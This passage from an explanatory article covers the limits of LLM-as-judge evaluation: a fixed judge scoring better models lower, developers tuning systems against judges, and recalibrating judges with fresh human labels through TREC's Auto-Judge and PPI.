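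A judge can also fail just because systems become better than it is. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. Two newer models get every question right that the judge does, plus some others, for totals of 85% and 90%. The first disagrees with the judge on 5% of questions and the second on 10%, so the judge gives the better model the lower score. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens under these conditions. Real models don't improve this neatly, but the closer they come to doing so, the less useful a fixed judge is for measuring progress.

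*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language account of Dietz's argument, gives reasons to doubt that the usual safeguards will last. Developers can train against a panel of judges or varied prompts just as they can against one judge. Dietz argues that human judgement is different because nobody can build it into a system in the same way. That is only partly true, since a reward model can learn to imitate human choices. But new human ratings can still show where the imitation is wrong, which the reward model's own scores can't do.

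Dietz therefore recommends checking the judge against new human judgements of current systems in every evaluation cycle. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) provides the infrastructure for this at TREC. Judges grade new submissions before the human assessments are available, and the organisers then measure how well the two agree on the ranking of systems and on individual responses. Human labels for a large evaluation campaign can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. A team can use the same labels to correct the judge's averages with PPI, if it chose the outputs to label at random from those of the current systems.
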